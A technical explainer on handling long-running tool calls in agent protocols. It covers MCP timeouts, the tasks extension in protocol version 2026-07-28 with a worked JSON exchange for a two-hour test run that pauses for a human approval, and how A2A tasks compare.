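# Long-running and asynchronous tool operations in agent protocols

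## How agent protocols carry a tool call, and why long calls fail

An agent protocol is a common message format through which an AI application uses programs outside itself. A language model only produces text, so when a chatbot looks up a flight or edits a file, software around the model reads a structured request from the model's text, runs it, and returns the result to the model. That request is a tool call, and an agent is, roughly, a model that works towards a goal through a series of tool calls. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, standardises tool calls between AI applications and the programs that offer tools. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how one agent hands work to another.

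MCP tool calls are synchronous by default, so the client sends a request and blocks until the server responds (Vaswani, *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, 2026). The wait is unnoticeable for a database query but becomes the main difficulty for a video conversion, a database migration or a large test run. MCP has changed its rules for such long calls more than once. It names its versions by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28.

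### A call that takes one second

Suppose a person asks an AI application, called the host, for the weather in Seattle. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), in version 2026-07-28 the host keeps the conversation, enforces consent and security policy, and coordinates the model. The host connects to each outside program, or server, through a separate client, a component that uses the protocol to communicate with only that server. The server offers tools, here one named get_weather, and may run on the same machine as the host or remotely. It receives the call but not the conversation. The model reads the list of tools the host provides, picks get_weather and fills in the location.

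The client turns that choice into a message. MCP uses JSON-RPC, a text format in which a request contains a method name (tools/call), parameters (the tool's name and its arguments) and an ID. The server's response repeats the ID so the client can match it to the request. A notification is a message without an ID, and it gets no response. Servers use notifications for updates such as progress on a task.

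Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists two standard transports for carrying messages in version 2026-07-28. With stdio, the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text over the subprocess's standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, the server is an independent process at a web address, and the client sends each message as its own HTTP POST. The server can reply with a single JSON object or open a response stream, which is an HTTP response that stays open in the Server-Sent Events (SSE) format. On that stream, the server can send notifications about that one request before the final response ends the stream.

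A JSON object is enough for the weather call. A second later, the client receives response 1, the host passes its text to the model, and the model writes a sentence about rain.

### The same call, two hours long

Amazon has built an MCP server around its internal test infrastructure, which runs suites of thousands of cases along with integration tests and performance benchmarks. Bansal and Chang (2025), in *SEP-1686*, the proposal that brought tasks into MCP, report that running such a suite while streaming its logs would take a single call lasting hours, which would time out on the client or the server. Suppose a server offers a two-hour suite as the tool run_test_suite, and a programmer asks an agent to run it and fix whatever fails. The message that calls the tool looks just like the one for the Seattle weather, except for the tool's name.

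The client's timeout will probably end the call first. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), for version 2026-07-28, says implementations should set a timeout for every request, and the sender should cancel the request when it expires. A client may restart the clock each time a progress notification arrives, but it should still enforce a maximum so that a misbehaving server cannot keep it waiting forever. Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) has the same rules for version 2025-11-25. Neither version specifies a timeout length, but 60 seconds recurs in practice. Hora's *Fixing "MCP error -32001"* gives it as the limit behind a common error message. A bug report from a user of Cursor's command-line agent, *ACP MCP client should reset JSON-RPC tool-call timeout on notifications/progress*, describes a server that sent progress every 20 to 30 seconds and still lost its call after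 about a minute. Time the user spent on an approval dialog seemed to count toward that minute. A vendor's guide and one user's complaint are thin evidence of how widespread the limit is, but where it applies, the two-hour test suite would be cut off after one minute.

An expired timeout can also stop the work, as well as lose the answer. Over Streamable HTTP in version 2026-07-28, a client cancels a request by closing its response stream. The server must treat a closed stream as cancellation and should stop the work as soon as practical, so a client that closes the stream after a timeout also tells the server to abandon the tests. In version 2025-11-25, the client was supposed to send a cancellation notification instead.

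Load balancers, proxies and gateways sit between a client and a remote server, and many of them close a connection that has been idle for a while. A slow integration test can easily be quiet for that long. For version 2026-07-28, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* encourages servers to keep long-lived streams open by sending an occasional comment line, which clients ignore. This helps only if the server has opened a stream, because a server that replies with one JSON object has nothing to send until the end. The same page calls a disconnect "unambiguous" because each request has its own stream. The server can therefore tell which request has ended, but not whether a proxy dropped a silent connection or a person pressed stop. The client must then send the request again under a new ID, since 2026-07-28 removed the means of resuming a broken stream. Rerunning the test suite wastes two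 hours, and rerunning a database migration could do real damage.

A host crash, or a laptop lid closed at minute ninety, is worse. With stdio, the server is the client's own subprocess and will often go down with it. Over HTTP, the server survives, but it detects a disconnect and should stop. Even if it continued the call, it would have nowhere to deliver the result, because the restarted client no longer has request 1 open. The core protocol also has no message for asking what happened to that request. Bansal and Chang complained in October 2025, when 2025-06-18 was the current protocol version, that a client could not ask for a call's status or collect a result it had missed, so it had to call the tool again. They add that when progress notifications stop, a client cannot tell a busy server from a lost request.

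Even if nothing breaks, an agent does nothing else for two hours when its host waits for the tool's result before letting the model continue. If a test fails five minutes in, the agent doesn't learn of it until the two hours are up. JSON-RPC doesn't require the host to wait, since request IDs allow several requests to be open at once. Bansal and Chang describe the problem spreading in one of Amazon's multi-agent systems, where slow agents held up the agents that had called them.

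### Two workarounds

Before MCP had tasks, server authors could keep one tool and make it wait. The MCP server starts the suite on the build system, checks every few seconds whether it has finished, and then returns the result. The model calls an ordinary tool and has nothing to keep track of. But the call still lasts two hours, so every failure above is still possible, and most of the remedies are on the client's side, which the server's author doesn't control. Hora advises raising the client's timeout, with five minutes as the example, and sending progress every five to ten seconds. Five minutes is far too short for a two-hour suite, and Hora also warns of a hard 60-second limit in TypeScript clients. Bansal and Chang also object to building a server that exists only to poll another system.

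The alternative is to split the tool into three. In the pattern that Bansal and Chang describe, start_test_suite returns a job ID at once, get_test_suite_status takes the ID and reports whether the job is running, and get_test_suite_result fetches the outcome. Each call takes about a second, so timeouts and idle connections are no longer a problem. A crash also does less harm if the host has saved the conversation, which contains the job ID. The agent can do other work between checks.

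The split leaves the model to check on the job. Each check takes a model turn, which somebody pays for. One check a minute over two hours makes 120 turns, nearly all of which show only that the tests are still running. Models check unreliably, and whether they check at all depends on how the prompt is worded. The host can't take over the checking, because the three tool names are only one server's convention and the next server may have five tools with other names. To the host, these are unrelated short calls, so it has no general way to show a person that a two-hour job is running or to offer a button that stops it.

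### An older problem

Web developers faced this problem long before agents existed. Since the 1990s, HTTP has had a status code, 202 Accepted, that a server returns to acknowledge a request it has not finished processing, usually with an address where the caller can check on it. Similarly, AWS Step Functions and Google's Workflows, which run multi-step jobs in the cloud, return an identifier when a job starts, and the caller uses it to look up the job's state. Most build and test pipelines work the same way. Bansal and Chang argued that because such systems already store state, logs and results, an MCP server in front of them could be a thin wrapper if the protocol had a standard way to tell the caller that a job has started and to check back later.

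MCP could not borrow the 202 status code, because stdio has no status codes and the protocol's messages are supposed to mean the same on every transport. Bansal and Chang rejected transport-level fixes partly for this reason. Streamable HTTP does use 202, but only to reply to a notification. The 2026-07-28 core defines no notifications for clients to send over HTTP, so the code has almost no use there.

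### Five versions

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts that release as the fifth. For long calls, the five brought the following:

- 2024-11-05: calls ran inside what Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* then described as a stateful session, over stdio or over HTTP+SSE, a transport that, in Archestra's *A short history of the MCP spec versions*, relied on a long-lived stream for the server's messages.
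- 2025-03-26: Streamable HTTP replaced HTTP+SSE, and progress notifications gained a field for a status message in words, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025).
- 2025-06-18: little changed directly, but the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025) adds elicitation, a server's request for more information from the user, so a call could now last as long as a person took to reply.
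- 2025-11-25: tasks arrived as an experimental feature, which the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025) describes as tracking durable requests, with results that the client fetches later.
- 2026-07-28: the core became stateless, tasks moved into an optional extension, and a broken response stream now loses the request, as the changelog from Model Context Protocol records.

*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) schedules the next version for 30 March 2027 and two versions a year after that. Products trail the specification. Anthropic announced general availability of tasks in Claude and Claude Code only on 24 November 2026, starting with its individual plans (ITmedia, *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？*). The two workarounds are therefore still in everyday use.

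The stateless core changes where a long job can be kept. In version 2025-11-25, a client had to begin with a handshake in which the two sides agreed on a protocol version and exchanged lists of supported features. Over HTTP, the server could then issue a session ID that the client repeated on every later request. This tied the client to the machine that had issued the ID, according to the Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate, and operators with many machines needed special routing and a shared session store. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* calls this "a hard wall" for its own cloud deployments. Version 2026-07-28 drops both the handshake and the session. Each request carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any machine can answer it.

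This is a gain for the test suite, since any machine with access to a running job's record can answer questions about it. It also means the job has no session to belong to. For state that must outlast a call, the maintainers generally advise in the release post from Model Context Protocol (2026) that a tool return an explicit handle, which the model later passes back as an argument. The earlier announcement gives the example of a shopping basket's ID and argues that this often works better than a hidden session, because the model can see the handle and reason about it.

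This is the split-tool pattern again, and the argument seems right for a basket, which changes only when the model acts on it. But a test run finishes without any action from the model, so something has to detect when it's done. Bansal and Chang wanted the host application to do this instead of the model.

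## The task in the Model Context Protocol

A host can check on a job only if every server keeps the same kind of record about it, which MCP calls a task. When the programmer's agent calls run_test_suite, the server can reply within a second with a task instead of the test results. The task has an ID, a status and, once the tests finish, the results. Ordinary code in the host reads the status, so the model doesn't use any turns to check it.

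MCP's experimental design of 2025-11-25 and its later extension both define a task as a durable state machine that tracks the server's progress on a request. The task is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states and changes state only by fixed rules. "Durable" means that the task's record outlives the request that created it, so a client that loses its connection can ask about the same task later.

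### Five statuses

| Status | Meaning | Possible next status |
|---|---|---|
| working | The server is processing the request | input_required, completed, failed, cancelled |
| input_required | The server needs an answer from the client before it can go on | working, completed, failed, cancelled |
| completed | The request has produced its result | none |
| failed | The request has broken down | none |
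| cancelled | The request ended through cancellation | none |

The moves in the last column come from the 2025-11-25 version of Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification, which also requires every task to start as `working`. The extension's specification, also titled *Tasks*, keeps the five statuses but lets a task start in a different one. For example, a server that finishes very quickly could return a task that is already `completed`, and the client would collect the result with its first check. In both designs the last three statuses are terminal, so a client can stop checking once it sees one.

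Bansal and Chang had proposed seven statuses. The release dropped `submitted`, for a request still in a queue, and `unknown`, a last resort for a server that has lost track of the work. Without `submitted`, a test suite that waits twenty minutes for a free machine shows as `working` the whole time. The server can explain the wait only in the status message, an optional line of free text that the host may show to the user or pass to the model.

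### Why "completed" can contain an error

A tool call can fail in two ways. If the tool runs but reports a problem, such as a missing branch or code that doesn't compile, the client receives an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a text that the model can read. If the request itself fails, for instance because the server's code threw an unhandled exception, the client receives a JSON-RPC error with a numeric code instead of a result.

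In the extension, a task should move to `failed` only because of a JSON-RPC error. If a task's result has `isError` set to true, the task is `completed`, and the specification forbids servers to mark it `failed`. The status describes the request, which ran the tool and returned a result.

This keeps a task interchangeable with an ordinary call. Checking a finished task returns exactly what the ordinary call would have returned, so a client library can poll internally and give the application the same kind of answer. In the official C# development kit, the automatic polling function returns the result when a task completes and throws an exception when it fails or is cancelled, according to the kit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*. If a compile error counted as failed, the application would get an exception instead of an explanation the model could read, and the model could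 no longer fix the code and try again.

The rule for how a task ends when its tool result has `isError` set has changed twice. Bansal and Chang's proposal ended the task as `completed`, but the released text of 2025-11-25 ends it as `failed`. *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the extension, went back to `completed`. Code written for the experimental version will therefore misread some tasks in the extension.

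A "completed" status doesn't mean that the work succeeded. A test suite that runs to the end and finds fourteen broken tests is completed, and so is one that never started because the code didn't compile. A host therefore has to check the result before it tells a person that the work went well. "Failed" is also ambiguous, since a server may mark a task failed once its time to live has run out.

### The experimental design of version 2025-11-25

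In version 2025-11-25, the client asks for a task by adding a field named `task` to the parameters of the call. The field can include a requested lifetime for the task's record, but the server may set a different one. The server replies with the task's ID, status and suggested polling interval, and starts the work.

Before requesting a task, a client has to check the opening handshake, where the server lists the kinds of request for which it accepts tasks, and the tool list, where a tool's execution.taskSupport flag can be required, optional or forbidden. A missing flag counts as forbidden. The server returns a "method not found" error if the client calls a "required" tool without the task field, and it should return the same error if the client adds the field to a call to a "forbidden" tool.

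Four methods operate on a task once it exists:

- tasks/get returns the current status at once, without the result.
- tasks/result returns the result. If the task is still running, the server must hold back its reply until the task reaches a terminal status.
- tasks/list returns the tasks that the caller may see, a page at a time.
- tasks/cancel asks the server to stop.

A server declares separately whether it offers the list and the cancellation.

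If the test suite needs the user's approval halfway through, the server moves the task to input_required, and the client learns this from its next tasks/get. The client should then call tasks/result, even though no result exists yet, because over HTTP that call gives the server an open stream on which to send its question. The client shows the user the question, returns the answer, closes the stream and goes back to polling.

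In this version, either the client or the server could host a task. A server that needed input from the user (elicitation) or text generated by the host's model (sampling) could send the request as a task and then poll the client for the answer. This arrangement suits an approval that might sit on the user's screen for an hour.

### Where the release left the proposal behind

SEP-1686 still has the status "Final", but a developer who builds from it will get several things wrong, starting with the task ID. In Bansal and Chang's design, the client generated the ID and sent it with the call. If the reply was lost, the client could repeat the call with the same ID, and the server would reject the duplicate. The rejection would confirm that the first call had arrived, and the retry would not start a second two-hour test run. However, a server in front of AWS Step Functions, for example, would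 have to record which client-generated ID belonged to which execution.

The argument relied on the server to notice duplicates, but the proposal made that check optional. The released text requires the receiver of the request to generate the ID, which spares servers the bookkeeping. However, a client that loses the first reply has no ID to use when asking about the task.

In the proposal, the original request stayed open and the server announced the new task in a separate notification, so a client could wait for whichever came first, the notification or the ordinary answer. The release replaced the notification with a direct reply. It also dropped a method for deleting tasks and added tasks/cancel.

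Bansal and Chang argued against requiring clients and servers to declare support for tasks in advance, although an earlier passage of the same document requires such a declaration. A client could try a task on any call, and a server without support would ignore the extra field. The release instead introduced the layered declarations. It also made tasks/result wait until the result was ready, whereas Bansal and Chang's version would have returned an error immediately if called too early. Both changes soon drew complaints.

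### Four faults

Chang, who had also co-written the first proposal, filed SEP-2663 with McCaffrey in April 2026, five months after the experimental design came out. They describe the handshake as "confusing, implicit, and easy to get wrong". A client cannot put the task field on every call, because some tools reject it. So it has to fetch the tool list before its first call, even when the tool to call is already known, and keep each tool's flag in memory.

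The tasks/result method has been called "a blocking trap". A client that sees input_required must call it to receive the question, and the call then lasts until the whole operation ends. This brings back the long-lived connection that tasks were supposed to remove. The released text does allow a client to drop the stream after answering, so a careful implementer could avoid holding it open for the whole operation. But the server still has to keep a stream open while the user decides how to answer, and many servers can't. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses MCP, also says that questions to the user still blocked, which defeated the purpose of tasks.

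A server that offers tasks/list has to determine which tasks each caller may see. If callers log in, the server can show them their own tasks. On the many servers without a login, a task is protected only because nobody else can guess its ID, and a list would reveal the IDs. Version 2025-11-25 already directed such servers not to offer the method. Sessions could have served as a fallback, but version 2026-07-28 removed them, and Chang and McCaffrey found no other way for a server to separate callers' tasks by itself.

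Another change made client-side tasks impossible. SEP-2260, a proposal that went into version 2026-07-28, allows a server to send a request only in connection with a request from the client. A server that polls a client about a task would break this rule.

Two of these faults, the handshake and the waiting reply, were design choices in the 2025-11-25 release that the first proposal had avoided. The other two come mostly from the move to a stateless protocol, which would have broken even a good design.

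### The redesign

Under the extension, a client now only declares that it can handle tasks, by including the identifier io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks among the capabilities it sends with each request. The server alone then decides, call by call, whether to return a task. The reply's resultType field is "complete" for an ordinary result and "task" for a task, and a client that has made the declaration must be ready for either. For example, run_test_suite could return its results in a second if the server still has them for an unchanged branch, and return a task otherwise.

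A client can't ask for a task, and it has no field for refusing one. It can prevent one by omitting the declaration from a request, because a server must not return a task for a request without it, whatever the client declared earlier. The server must then run the call in the ordinary way or, if it cannot, return error -32021, "missing required client capability", with the name of the extension. Chang and McCaffrey's text uses the draft's number for this error, -32003, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the renumbering in the final release.

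Another, milder proposal would have kept the client's request for a task and only allowed the server to answer with an immediate result. Chang and McCaffrey rejected it because they wanted tasks to be the normal form for any long-running operation, and because an experimental feature could still change radically. The per-tool flag remains as a server-side setting in mcpkit, a Go library that they name as the reference implementation. mcpkit's *Tasks Tutorial* describes a server that itself reads the flag to decide whether a call should, may or must not become a task.

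The server must create the task durably before it replies, which means it may not send the task ID until a tasks/get with that ID would succeed. Without this rule, a client that gets "task not found" just after the call can't tell whether the server lost the task or hasn't finished recording it. The rule adds some delay on systems that spread their data over many machines. Despite the word "durably", the task doesn't have to survive a restart, because a record in one machine's memory satisfies the rule.

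In the extension, tasks/get returns a task's status and, depending on that status, its result, its error or the open questions. This combines two older methods, so the extension drops tasks/result. A tasks/get request changes nothing on the server, so it is idempotent and a client or proxy can repeat it safely. Earlier drafts let the client send its answers with tasks/get to save a round trip, but if the network lost the reply and the client repeated the request, it would have submitted the person's approval a second time.

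The client sends answers through a separate method, tasks/update. Each input request has a key, and the client returns its answer under the same key. The server must not reuse a key for a different question during the life of a task, so the client can recognise a question it has already shown. The server should ignore an answer to a question that is no longer open. Without these rules, "approve-1" could first mean "overwrite the staging database" and later "deploy to production", and a person's delayed yes to the first could count as a yes to the second.

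The server acknowledges a tasks/update with an empty result, possibly before the task's status has changed. If the client answers only some of the server's questions, the server may accept those answers, and the task then stays in input_required until the rest arrive.

A server can use input requests only after the task exists. If it needs an answer before it decides to start, such as which branch to test, it returns the question in place of a result, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Chang and McCaffrey advise servers to settle all such questions before returning the task. They also require hosts to treat a question inside a task with the same caution as any other question from a server, because a task "is not a higher-trust channel".

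The extension covers only `tools/call` for now. Chang and McCaffrey call the 2025-11-25 design a stopgap from before MCP supported extensions, and they expect the extension to move into the core protocol once enough products use it. The two designs are incompatible. A server on version 2026-07-28 must ignore the old `task` field and respond to `tasks/result` with a "method not found" error.

### One test run from call to result

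The following exchange uses version 2026-07-28 with the extension. The values are invented, and the fields are the specification's. At 09:00 the client sends this call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "run_test_suite",
    "arguments": { "branch": "release-4" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
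      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": { "form": {} },
        "extensions": { "io.modelcontextprotocol/tasks": {} }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The client declares two things: it can show a person a form, and it can handle tasks. It has to repeat the tasks declaration with every later request about the task, or the server will return error -32021. The server books the job on the build system, saves the record and replies. The client reads this result:

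```json
{
  "resultType": "task",
  "taskId": "c41f0a7e-52d8-4b1e-9a36-7d20e8f5b913",
  "status": "working",
  "statusMessage": "Running unit tests",
  "createdAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "ttlMs": 14400000,
  "pollIntervalMs": 30000
}
```

Request 1 finished in about a second, so it won't time out. The server may discard the task after 14,400,000 milliseconds (four hours), and the suggested polling interval is thirty seconds. The client should write the task ID to disk so that it can resume polling after a crash.

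At 09:00:30 the client sends request 2, a tasks/get with the task ID as its only argument. Over HTTP it also copies the ID into a header named Mcp-Name, so that a load balancer can pass the request to the machine that has the record. The server returns the task again, still working. The reply's resultType is "complete", which means that the answer to request 2 is complete, though the tests still have most of two hours to run. Two of the specification's examples show "task" at this point, which breaks the specification's own rule.

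Just before 09:40 the unit tests end. The integration tests will overwrite a shared staging database, and the team's server asks a person before it does that. The client's check at 09:40 is request 81, and the result now contains a question:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "taskId": "c41f0a7e-52d8-4b1e-9a36-7d20e8f5b913",
  "status": "input_required",
  "createdAt": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
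  "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-01T09:39:48Z",
  "ttlMs": 14400000,
  "pollIntervalMs": 30000,
  "inputRequests": {
    "overwrite-staging": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Integration tests will overwrite the staging database. Go ahead?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "approve": { "type": "boolean" } },
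          "required": ["approve"]
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The host shows the programmer a form with the question. She is in a meeting until 10:05, and the client goes on checking. In total, 51 checks return the same question, and because the key is always overwrite-staging, the host shows one form and not 51. When she agrees, the client sends request 132, a tasks/update with these parameters:

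```json
{
  "taskId": "c41f0a7e-52d8-4b1e-9a36-7d20e8f5b913",
  "inputResponses": {
    "overwrite-staging": {
      "action": "accept",
      "content": { "approve": true }
    }
  }
}
```

The content has to match the form. The specification's example mistakenly asks for a field called name and gets back one called input. The server returns an empty result. The next check, request 133, may still show input_required, because the answer can take a moment to reach the stored record. The client has recorded that it answered this key, so it does not ask her again. If the reply to request 132 had been lost, the client could have resent the answer, and the server should have ignored the duplicate. The response to request 134 shows the task as working.

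The tests end at 11:25, two hours of work plus 25 minutes of waiting. Request 293 returns the last state of the task, which includes the following fields:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "taskId": "c41f0a7e-52d8-4b1e-9a36-7d20e8f5b913",
  "status": "completed",
  "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-01T11:25:22Z",
  "result": {
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "4198 tests passed, 14 failed" }
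    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host passes the text to the model, and the agent starts working on the fourteen failures. Of the 293 requests, 291 were checks, and none of the checks required a model turn.

The server's author set `isError` to `false` because the tool worked and the broken tests are what it found. Another author might set it to `true`, and the task's status would still be `completed`. If the build system had gone down at 10:30 and caused the call to end in a JSON-RPC error, the status would be `failed`, and the task would have that error instead of a result.

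The programmer could also have refused. The protocol sends a refusal to the server in the same way as consent, but it does not specify what the tool does next. The server might skip the integration tests and complete the task, or end it early.

### Who supports the extension in late 2026

Libraries are ahead of the products people use in supporting the extension. The C# kit supports it from version 2.0, and only over protocol version 2026-07-28. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 used the experimental design, and the kit provides no compatibility between the two. If only one side has upgraded, the client gets an ordinary tool result, so the two-hour suite is again a single two-hour call. In contrast, mcpkit's *Tasks v2 Migration* describes how to run both designs on one server while clients move over. FastestMCP, a third-party Elixir library, lets servers and clients declare the extension, also only over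 the new protocol version, according to its *Protocol Extensions*.

There is less evidence for the two most common languages, TypeScript and Python. The second version of the TypeScript kit uses the 2025 protocol unless a developer explicitly switches to 2026-07-28, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, and the extension depends on that switch. The Python kit supports the new version. *MCP Clients*, a page on the unofficial site modelcontextprotocol.info, reports that version 2.3.0 of the kit declared no extension when the site ran it against a test server in October 2026. The runs didn't request one, so the test can't show whether the kit is able to declare it.

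Library support also leaves much to the server's author. The C# SDK includes an in-memory task store meant for development and tests, so an operator with several machines has to write a shared one. In the example, the approval could reach a different machine from the one running the tests, and unless the store passes it on, the tests will keep waiting for it. Once the author enables the store, the SDK turns every call from a client that supports tasks into a task, including the one-second weather lookup.

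Two of the kit's behaviors affect approvals. Inside a task, it skips the usual check that the client can show a form, on the assumption that a client that accepts tasks also accepts the questions that come with them. A host that can't show forms could therefore receive a request for approval and be unable to display it. The polling function also guards against stuck servers. If the client has answered every question and the task still shows input_required for sixty checks in a row, the client tries to cancel the task and gives up. With a check every five seconds, that takes five minutes. According to the documentation, a low threshold can also catch servers that are merely slow to ask their next question.

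Host support for tasks started from almost nothing. In August 2026 the vendor Zuplo checked 22 clients and development kits and found that only two, the Python kit and a debugging tool called MCP Inspector, had reached version 2026-07-28. Anthropic had presented Tasks as part of the new release in July, and customers such as Figma and Intuit welcomed it, but Tasks was not among the extensions Anthropic listed as already working in Claude. The protocol's official list of clients, the *Extension Support Matrix*, had eleven entries that month and no column for tasks. Volunteers maintain that list, so the column may only have been missing because nobody had added it.

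The best measurement comes from modelcontextprotocol.info, which connected Claude Code 2.1.292 to its test server on 26 October 2026. Claude Code used the new protocol version but declared support only for elicitation and roots (a feature for sharing folder locations), so a server could not have returned a task to it. The test used a health check, and a working session might declare more.

There is little information about support in other hosts. The site also read the documentation of Cursor, VS Code, Zed and Gemini CLI and found that none named a protocol version. In late November, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the official introduction to the extension, said only that "Host support varies by client." A server author who wants to offer a two-hour test suite today has to plan for clients that don't declare support for the extension. For those clients, returning error -32021 is better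 than accepting an ordinary call that will time out after a minute, and offering the three split tools is better than either.

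## Tasks between agents and background jobs at model providers

In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), the task is the basic unit of work. Google created A2A, which moved in August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant whose manager agent reads the inventory through MCP and orders ingredients from suppliers' agents through A2A. The suppliers' agents quote prices and delivery and manage the order as a task.

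Guides to A2A from 2025 are now misleading because version 1.0 renamed most of the protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation lists the changes. For example, the method `message/send` became `SendMessage`, and the status `working` became `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. A client has to state its version in a header on every request, and an agent must read a missing header as version 0.3. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that a client on 0.3 gets an error from an agent that supports only 1.0. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* describe the connector's move from 0.3.0 to 1.0.0 in August 2026 as a breaking change.

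### How a message becomes a task

A client first reads the agent's card, a JSON document that lists the agent's address, skills and optional features. An MCP tool has defined arguments, but an A2A skill has only a description, some tags and perhaps a few sample prompts, so the client writes its request in free text. The sample card in A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is for a route planner, and one of its prompts asks for a drive to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. The specification also assumes that agents don't show each other their plans, memory or tools, so the client doesn't see how the agent carries out the request.

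The client sends the goal with `SendMessage`, as text, files or structured data, and the agent replies with either a message or a task. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* recommends a message for a quick answer and a task for work worth tracking. Some agents use messages to settle what the job is, then create a task for it. Others always return a task, even for a trivial question. In one of the specification's examples, the client asks about today's weather and gets a completed task whose output is a one-line report.

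By default, the agent replies to `SendMessage` only when the task has ended or needs something from the client. With default settings, a request to run the two-hour test suite therefore stays open for two hours. If the client sets the field `returnImmediately` to true, the agent returns the task as soon as it exists. The specification contradicts itself about when the agent must reply. Its description of `SendMessage` requires an immediate reply in every case, while its description of the field requires the agent to wait unless the client asks otherwise. A client should therefore set the field explicitly.

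The agent generates the task ID, and the client can't propose one. As in MCP, a client that loses the first reply doesn't know the ID of its task. The client does choose an ID for its own message, which the agent may use to recognise a repeat. Agents don't have to check for repeats, so retrying could start a second test run.

### Nine statuses

The table leaves out the prefix `TASK_STATE_`, which every status in version 1.0 has.

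| Status | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | The agent has acknowledged the task | In progress |
| WORKING | The agent is processing the task | In progress |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | The agent needs more input from the user | Interrupted |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | The agent needs authorization | Interrupted |
| COMPLETED | The task has finished successfully | Terminal |
| FAILED | The task has finished with an error | Terminal |
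| CANCELED | Cancellation ended the task before completion | Terminal |
| REJECTED | The agent has decided not to do the work | Terminal |
| UNSPECIFIED | The state is unknown | None |

Most of these are older than version 1.0. The July 2025 edition of A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* already included rejected tasks and tasks that wait for authorization. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* reference uses the same definitions for its own A2A service.

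An A2A agent can reject a task at the start, or later if it finds that it can't or won't continue. MCP has no rejected status, so a tool that refuses a task has to return an error. In A2A, "completed" means the task succeeded, but a completed task in the MCP extension can contain a tool's error. Software that passes MCP tasks on to A2A clients should therefore check the `isError` field before it reports a task as completed.

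When an A2A agent needs input, it attaches its question to the task's status as an ordinary message. In the specification's example, the client writes "Book me a flight" and the agent asks where from and where to. The client answers with a new message that contains the task's ID. The message has no field that identifies the question it answers, so a late "yes" could be counted as the answer to the wrong question. The keys in MCP's extension protect against this. An A2A client can reduce the risk by repeating the question in its answer.

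An agent can use the authorization status when it lacks an access token for another service or needs a person's approval before doing something destructive. It must normally explain what it needs in the status message. The specification advises sending the credential to the agent over a separate secure channel instead of in A2A messages, because every agent that forwards a message could read the credential. The agent may then resume immediately without another message from the client, so a client that isn't polling or subscribed to updates can miss the change.

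A client may itself be an agent working on someone else's task. It can then set that task to `AUTH_REQUIRED`, passing the request up a chain of agents until it reaches someone who can grant it. The team's question about overwriting the staging database would fit either this status or `INPUT_REQUIRED`. The specification treats human approval as authorization, but developers may reasonably choose either status, so a host has to watch for both to catch every approval request.

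### Artifacts and follow-up requests

An A2A task returns its results as artifacts, such as documents, images or data, each with its own ID. A finished test run might have two artifacts, a summary and a log file. Agents should not deliver results in messages. The specification doesn't require agents to keep every message, and a client that reconnects may have missed some, so clients and agents must not rely on messages to deliver critical information.

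An agent can publish artifacts while the task is still running. A client that asks for the task's state also gets its artifacts, and an agent that supports streaming can send a long artifact in pieces, with a marker on the last one. The agent decides how much to publish early, and may publish nothing until the end.

A finished task can't restart, and an agent must answer any further message to it with an error. To change something, the client sends a new message with the same context ID, which groups related tasks and messages. The message can also list the earlier tasks it refers to. *Life of a Task* gives the example of a client that asks for a picture of a sailboat and then asks for the boat to be red. The second request creates a second task. The new picture has the same file name as the old one but a new artifact ID, and the client must track which version is current because the protocol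 doesn't.

Under this rule, each output belongs to exactly one request, so a developer can trace it back. The rule also allows parallel work. Once a task has booked a flight to Helsinki, two new tasks in the same context can book the hotel and a snowmobile trip at the same time. But the agent has to remember enough of the context to know what "the boat" refers to, and it may discard old contexts. The specification says only that agents should document when they do so.

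### MCP tasks and A2A tasks compared

| | MCP tasks extension, version 2026-07-28 | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated work | One call to a named tool, with arguments | A message that states a goal |
| Who decides that a task exists | The server, if the client has declared support | The agent, for any client |
| How a client finds its tasks | Only by task ID | By ID, or with `ListTasks` |
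| What a client can send during the work | Answers to open questions, or a request to cancel | Any message that the agent accepts, or a request to cancel |
| What a client can see before the end | A line of status text and any open questions | Status messages and artifacts |
| How the next request relates to the last | No link in the protocol | A new task in the same context |

In both protocols, the side that does the work decides whether to create a task. An MCP client can prevent this by not declaring support for tasks, but an A2A client cannot. The default waiting rule makes this less of a problem, because a client that sets nothing usually receives a finished task and can read its artifacts immediately.

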